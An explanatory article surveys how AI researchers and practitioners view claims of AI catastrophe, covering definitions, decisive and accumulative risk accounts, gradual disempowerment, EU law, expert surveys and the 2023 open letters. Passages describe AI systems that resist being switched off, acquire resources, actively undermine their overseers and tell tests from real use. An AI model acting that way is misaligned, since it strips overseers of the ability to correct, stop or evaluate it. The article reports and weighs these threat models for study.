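# How data scientists and AI practitioners respond to claims that AI could cause a catastrophe

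## Background: the claim, the groups and the terms

Some scholars and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that AI could wipe out humanity or damage civilisation so badly that it never recovers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 government summit, traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures in computing. The claim became a public dispute after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people who build and study AI have signed rival open letters about it (in 2023), answered surveys and, in September 2026, issued warnings from inside the companies that train the most capable models.

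### Existential, catastrophic and systemic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count, even if nobody died. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, which humanity might survive and recover from. An example is terrorists using an AI system to help engineer a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's people. A systemic risk is the risk that failures spread through connected systems until the whole breaks down. If most large banks relied on the same AI model to approve loans and payments, and the model failed everywhere on one day, credit would stop, then wages, then food deliveries.

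Scholars disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), give a common definition as "human extinction or catastrophes judged to be of a similar magnitude", which could include the dictatorship. The definition in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, which Congress adopted in December 2022, covers only extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and she surveys definitions that might be useful. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore give different odds of an "existential" disaster because they define the term differently.

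"Systemic risk" causes more confusion, because the EU's AI Act uses the phrase in a narrower sense, for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact. A model that helped people make weapons could pose such a risk without any chain of failures. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase differently, for harms that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as job losses.

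Cascading risk has its own research tradition. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes how small local shocks can set off much larger ones, and how slow stresses can wear down the world's ability to withstand a disaster. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* treats this tradition and the study of worst cases as two strands of research with few connections, though each is plainly relevant to the other.

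### Terms in the argument about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Researchers set the threshold differently, so two forecasts of AGI may be about quite different systems.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

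In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes the fear that the new versions would arrive before people could understand them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It can fail in undramatic ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

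Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. A system built to cure a disease and one built to sell shoes would both fail if someone switched them off, so on this argument both would have a reason to prevent that.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they gradually lose control.

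P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some people count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### Who the practitioners are

"Practitioner" here means anyone who builds, studies or applies AI for a living. The term covers people with very different jobs, but not most of the scholars who do the most to develop the general theory of catastrophe.

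Global-risk scholars study all kinds of threats to humanity, including AI. Their field is small. Jehn and colleagues searched a bibliographic database in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mentioned global catastrophic or existential risk, of which 1,105 remained after screening. The number of documents published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, followed closely by climate change. Most of the work comes from the United States and the UK, and a small group of authors writes much of it.

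AI safety researchers work on the technical problem of keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and many of them are concerned about human extinction. AI ethics researchers study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and ask who should be held responsible. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as a problem of justice.

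Academic machine learning researchers develop the field's methods, but most of them do not write about AI safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to identify those on safety or ethics. They found 6,442, or about 6%. If anything, this overstates the share, since three of the twelve conferences specialise in those subjects. A headline about what "AI researchers" think is therefore mostly about people who do not work on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

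Staff at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Their testimony carries weight because they see those models before the public does, but they are also paid by the companies whose products they are judging.

The remaining group is data scientists and engineers who apply models in banks, hospitals, shops and government offices. They often use models that another company trained, and their daily problems are forecasts that grow less accurate and chatbots that invent answers. They publish less than the other groups, so their opinions are harder to find.

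These groups overlap only in part. Safety research took much of its early agenda from Bostrom and other writers on existential risk, and Jehn and colleagues found that papers on AI and the founding texts of global-risk research still share many references. The links between safety and ethics are thinner. Roytburg and Miller looked at authors with at least two papers in their collection and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. Yet 51% of those authors counted as "mixed", because their papers matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. So many researchers work on both subjects but rarely write with someone from the other side. The study also reports that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. Shuffling the labels at random gives 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network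 rather than from the division between the fields.

Individuals work across these groups more easily. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who takes the danger seriously, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a leading sceptic, were both senior advisers on the report by Bengio and colleagues. Its industry reviewers came from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

### The claim before ChatGPT

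For years the claim came mainly from philosophers, and the people who built AI paid it little attention. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that this changed quickly as people read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico and two open letters appeared. (Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which ran the conference, so this is an interested party's account.) The best-known reply came that February from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, Ng saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that would "turn evil", and compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016),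 in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted Ng repeating the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Others in the field took the matter more seriously. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, described entering AI research full of excitement and then, after two years of hearing economists, philosophers and the press, feeling a "persistent sense of unease".

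### What AI can do in late 2026

The AI systems now under discussion do more than the ChatGPT of 2022, which answered questions in text. Companies now deploy agents, which are AI systems that run code, operate other software and change the systems they connect to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. On some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, models outscore experts with PhDs. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and those tests have become harder to trust because models can often distinguish a test from real use. Figures like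 these date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer models have since exceeded that figure. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require. By July, Casper and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

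### Likelihood, priority and policy

A practitioner who rejects "the AI doom story" may be rejecting any of three claims: that a catastrophe is likely, that it should worry people more than other problems do, or that governments and companies should take some particular step to prevent it. Someone can accept any of these claims while rejecting the others, but much of the public debate treats them as one.

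Opinions on likelihood span nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. In the estimates that Scribner collected in September 2026, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20% and Hinton between 10% and 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These people were answering different questions, so their numbers shouldn't be averaged. Hinton also says that anyone who offers a number is "just making a wild guess".

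Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Experts who agree about what today's models can do may still disagree about how future models will behave or how careful their owners will be.

How much priority a risk deserves depends on how it compares with other problems, not only on its probability. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance might still rank it first, because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million deaths in expectation. Someone else might accept the arithmetic but distrust the 1% estimate, and prefer to spend money on harms that people already suffer. Ng's remark about Mars was a judgement about priority, based on timing and usefulness. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands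 of years, but said that nobody could work on the problem productively now. The remark doesn't show what Ng would have said if the danger had seemed close. Ng told Splinter that the bigger worry was that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

Whether someone thinks catastrophe is likely does not settle which policies they support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the case for loss of control only weakly plausible, yet recommends that regulators keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to it. A researcher who thinks catastrophe likely may still oppose a pause in one country because they expect less careful rivals elsewhere to carry on. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave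 society exposed. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. Casper and colleagues published a research agenda that calls for better tests of loss of control without asking anyone to state a p(doom). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including people from companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. They were already interested in safety research, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

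## How researchers of global and systemic risk present AI as a catastrophe

Scholars of global risk have two main accounts of how AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Either a misaligned superintelligence takes control in a single decisive event, or smaller harms accumulate until institutions fail. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) named these the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. They rest on quite different assumptions about the technology that practitioners work on.

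### A single decisive event

The decisive account is the older of the two, and most people who have heard of AI doom have heard this version. Its best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence with orders to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer builds an AI system far more capable than any person.
2. The system's goal differs from what people want. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant system could have a silly goal.
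3. The system works out that it will make more paperclips if nobody can switch it off and if it controls more computers, factories and energy. This is instrumental convergence at work.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier. More computing power makes the system more capable, which helps it to acquire more computing power, and people have less and less chance to intervene.
5. The system turns the world's resources into paperclips, and humanity dies out.

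The decisive account depends most on step 4. Developers often find that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, and they fix it. A wrong goal becomes a catastrophe only if the system gets so far ahead that nobody can correct it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with ecosystems, where predators that multiply too fast run out of prey and their numbers fall. On the decisive account, nothing similar would hold back a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of the account in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many sceptics reject step 4 because they expect the physical world and other people to slow any such system down.

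The emphasis on one event comes partly from how catastrophe is defined. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. By that definition, a slow collapse would not be a catastrophe, no matter how bad the outcome.

### Harms that accumulate

The accumulative account uses concepts from the study of systemic risk, much of which grew out of bank failures. In a cascade, one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them fail too. In feedback, frightened customers withdraw their savings from healthy banks, which weakens those banks and frightens more customers. The extent of the damage depends on how fragile the banks are, because banks with thin reserves and similar investments tend to fail together.

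Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, apply these ideas to AI and describe four ways a local fault could become systemic. Many firms might rely on a single model, so that one error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Several models trained on similar data might make the same mistake at the same time. A model inside a social network might produce harmful material that the network's recommendations then spread. A model used by a police force might build old biases into decisions about where to send officers. None of these failures requires an especially clever model, because the danger comes from what people have connected to it.

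Kasirzadeh extends the reasoning to existential risk. Under the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society's ability to cope until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The process has four stages. First, something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one model. Second, the fault spreads to systems that depend on that model. Third, other systems build on the faulty output and amplify it, sometimes in a loop. Fourth, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

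Her worked example, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. Citizens who suspect state surveillance censor themselves. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

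Society survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems whose errors were minor in calm conditions begin to fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

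The argument depends most on its last step, from terrible damage to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but poor evidence that societies cannot recover from them, since most economies did. Kasirzadeh also does not discuss a mismatch between her theory and her scenario. In her theory, a modest disturbance could destroy a society that is already fragile enough, but the trigger in her scenario is an attack on the electricity supply of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

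Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that recognising the complexity is an advantage, because it leads regulators to look for thresholds and early warning signs. She does not say where those thresholds lie. Until someone can estimate them, it will be hard to tell whether a society is approaching collapse or going through a temporary decline.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

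A few months before ChatGPT's release, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a more modest argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They asked whether the AI of the time could make other catastrophes more likely. They took the term "risk factor" from Ord, who uses it for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

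They trace several chains, and none of them assumes AGI:

- Recommendation systems promote content that makes people angry. Voters become more polarised and less well informed, so the public resists vaccines or masks in the next pandemic, and legislatures fail to act on climate change.
- Countries race each other to build AI. Tension between them rises, and with it the chance that one nuclear power attacks another.
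- The same race tempts developers to cut corners on safety. If the habit lasts until someone builds AGI, the result could be the decisive catastrophe described above.
- AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, which makes a permanent worldwide dictatorship easier to establish.

Each chain is plausible, and several begin with harms that researchers have documented. But their importance depends on the size of the effect, which could be very small. For example, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. They don't estimate how much AI raises the total risk, and they deliberately leave out ways it might lower it, such as by helping scientists respond to a pandemic. Their paper shows that today's AI could contribute to existential risk, but not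 that AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people lose influence because nobody needs them any more. This could happen while companies and governments keep working, and even if individual AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need their work.

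If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would fall as a share of the economy, and the people who used to earn them would lose influence. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy produces. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

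Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and obey the law without constant force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies supply the tax revenue and machines replace the soldiers, a government can ignore its people much more easily. AI also removes a cultural safeguard. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after it had no human followers left.

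Kulveit and colleagues consider whether one institution could correct another, for instance if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. They argue that this would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them.

The argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need those people. The closest real test is the "rentier state", a state that gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that rulers who need less from their citizens also listen to them less. Norway is one exception, because it remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

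*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to catastrophe, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. It concludes that managing this risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and provides for people. That is awkward for engineers, because a system they build could pass every safety test and still contribute to the problem.

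The most detailed criticism of these slow scenarios comes from Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. History suggests that people fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries would also follow different paths. The European Union, with its stronger employment protections, might absorb job losses better than the United States.

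This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, though she says little about what would cause them. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with AI police could shut down protests before they had any effect. The historical cases don't settle the matter either, because the Luddites lost. Jedlička replies that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. If so, a quiet slide into irrelevance looks less likely, but he describes severe social conflict instead, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

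### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the scholars above. *Article 51* puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The law presumes such capabilities if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The risk itself must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products that other firms build on the model.

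A scholar of banking crises would recognize only the requirement that the model's products can spread the harm. Scholars look for systemic risk in the connections between the parts of a system, whereas the Act defines it by the abilities of one very powerful part. Hacker and colleagues conclude that, on the most defensible reading, a danger counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. An older model that thousands of banks relied on could therefore cause a financial crisis without ever having posed a "systemic risk" in the legal sense. A model could also drop out of the class because a rival released a better one, even if people kept using it as before.

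Hacker and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as sparing small companies the paperwork. But they think the law should present this limit as a choice about whom to regulate and keep it out of the definition of systemic risk. They also point out that the EU's online platform law, the Digital Services Act, uses "systemic risk" more broadly, to cover threats to elections and fundamental rights on any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

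The guidance for companies puts more emphasis on sudden disasters. Experts drafting the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the compulsory list. A lawyer at an AI company who talks about systemic risk is therefore likely to mean something closer to the decisive account than to the accumulative one.

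### How likely people in the field think it is

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, partly because nine people answered 70% or more. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

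The question asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another said that a future in which human preferences still had a major influence would not count as disempowerment.

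The organisers also asked where the field should put more effort. Forty-three of the 59 leading figures wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On misaligned AI taking over, the decisive account that may be the field's most famous story, they leaned very slightly towards doing less (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). This may be because they believe that it already gets more of the money and staff, rather than because they think it unlikely.

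The organisers acknowledged that the survey is skewed as a measure of expert opinion, since people who think existential risk is negligible don't go to a summit about it. One critic added that the guests came largely from a single cluster of like-minded people, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the reading list had promoted the danger of human takeover before the poll. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos got the most prominence, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This reply answers the criticism of the reading list better than the criticism of the guest list. The figures measure how worried a group of committed specialists is, and they can't replace the much larger surveys of AI researchers.

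### Criticism from inside the field

The best-known attack on the field's methods came from two of its own members, Cremer and Kemp. They posted a paper in December 2021, while Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER in Cambridge, and later developed it into *Democratising Risk* (2024). *Democratising Risk* argues that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the view that morality means creating as much total happiness as possible, and the belief that the far future matters most.

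Cremer and Kemp also object to how existential catastrophe is defined. Bostrom's original work counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people would agree, and Cremer and Kemp think it undemocratic for a small and well-funded group to define humanity's worst outcomes by values that most people don't hold. They largely accept that nearly every moral view condemns extinction, and suggest studying its causes separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. Their objection therefore weakens claims about lost "potential" more than it weakens the claim that AI might kill everyone.

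Cremer and Kemp also distrust the expected-value calculations. In an example from Bostrom, a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future amounts to 10⁵² expected lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would then save 10³² lives in expectation, far more than are alive today. With numbers this large, even a very unlikely danger can outweigh any present suffering. People who worry about AI usually answer that they don't need such calculations, because the probability is not tiny. If the summit's median of 25% is roughly right, concern for people alive today is reason enough to act. But Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well, and the range of specialists' estimates, from 5% to 95%, supports that doubt.

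Cremer and Kemp say the field looks for single hazards that could kill everyone and neglects the weaknesses that turn a hazard into a disaster. They warn that researchers who work this way "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process raises the overall chance of catastrophe in the world as it is. The accumulative and risk-factor papers address much of this criticism, but Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate "direct" risks from mere risk factors.

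Cremer and Kemp's last two criticisms are about policy. They accuse the field of treating new technology as inevitable, and point to a 1976 treaty that seems to have curbed research into weather modification for war. They report the usual reply, that competing states and companies will build anything that gives them a large advantage. AI offers far more military and commercial advantage than rainmaking did, so the treaty is a weak precedent, but it does show that governments can give up a technology. Cremer and Kemp also fear what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers. For example, fear of nuclear war helped give American presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

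Cremer and Kemp reject much of the field's reasoning about likelihood and priority, but they do not say that AI is safe. They are open to stronger restrictions than the people they criticise. They fault Ord, for example, for recommending research on safe AGI when he could have recommended delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

### Which account practitioners would recognise

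The accumulative account is closer to most data scientists' and engineers' experience because it begins with things that go wrong at work, such as a bug in one model that breaks the systems depending on it, corrupted data in a shared training pipeline, a biased lending tool, or a leak of personal information. The decisive account begins with a system more capable than any they have used. Safety testers at frontier companies may find it more familiar than a bank's data scientist would, because they already deal with the behaviour Casper and colleagues described, which undermines human control.

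Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative account can reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction, because it treats present harms as a cause of extinction. Her argument is conceptual, and neither she nor Kulveit and colleagues tested whether practitioners find the account more convincing. The summit survey doesn't show this either, because it combined both outcomes in one question and asked people who were already concerned. A proper test would randomly give similar groups of engineers one account or the other and compare their answers.

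Familiarity may not be enough. Kasirzadeh herself cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who fears extinction, said that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". A practitioner can also accept every harm in the MISTER scenario and still reject the collapse at the end, since someone who repairs failing models every week has seen nearly all of the failures get fixed.

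## The 2023 letters on pausing AI and on extinction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next six months, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest models, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, said they had changed their minds about the danger. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that grouped extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the arguments were old, but many of the people now making them were AI developers.

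### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to cover every important developer, and to be imposed by governments if companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how well developers followed them. The signatories also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that existing products could stay on sale and most AI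 research could continue.

The letter combined two kinds of worry. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether people should build minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. The footnotes cite a similarly mixed set of works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper on present-day AI as a risk factor, and a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models by the ethics researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

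Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed. Executives of the major AI companies did not sign, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted. The Institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

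No pause followed. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. (Their total of over 50,000 signatures is hard to reconcile with the Institute's lower figure.) Almost none of those who replied had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

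These people worried mostly about near-term problems such as misinformation, better phishing emails, lost jobs, and the power of a few large firms. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, so it can't give reliable percentages, but it does show that some people signed a letter about losing control of civilisation for other reasons.

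### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton, aged 75, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and he denied leaving to criticise the company. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to doing so. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported that he also feared what people might do with AI in the meantime, such as manipulating elections or instigating violence.

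One of his reasons, which Bengio later summarised, was that digital machines can pass on what they have learned far faster than brains can. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a person would have to talk for more than two days without a break to convey one megabyte, which a computer can copy almost instantly. Many copies of a model could each learn something different and pool the results. On this argument, even a machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would overtake people.

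Hinton, the most famous person to warn about AI that spring, nevertheless opposed the pause, the best-known proposal for dealing with it. He told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated in June.

Bengio, the founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal, gave two different explanations of his position. *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* gives his reasons for signing the March letter, which mainly concern how people might use AI. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, and someone could use that against democracy. Powerful tools could also concentrate power in a few companies or countries. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", because distant risks are uncertain and harm to people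 alive today is much more tangible.

By August Bengio was more worried about losing control of AI itself. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes how this happened. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the control problem and followed the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so he carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT had, and he suspected that little had changed except the amount of computing power and data. He had himself spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. His new estimate for reaching it was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He began to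 read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio changed his mind because AI had improved so quickly that an argument he already knew now seemed urgent, even though ChatGPT had not escaped anyone's control. A researcher who found ChatGPT less surprising, or who expected progress to stall, could look at the same evidence and stay calm. Bengio acknowledges this, and that people on all sides, including him, may be biased. He writes that researchers find it painful to think their life's work might be destructive and are tempted to dismiss the thought. He also mentions that his 20-month-old grandchild is very much on his mind.

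He compares the disagreement to one between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and, being careful about what a scientist should claim, thought the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard was concerned with what a government should prepare for, so he thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions.

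### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with other "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), signed both this statement and the March letter.

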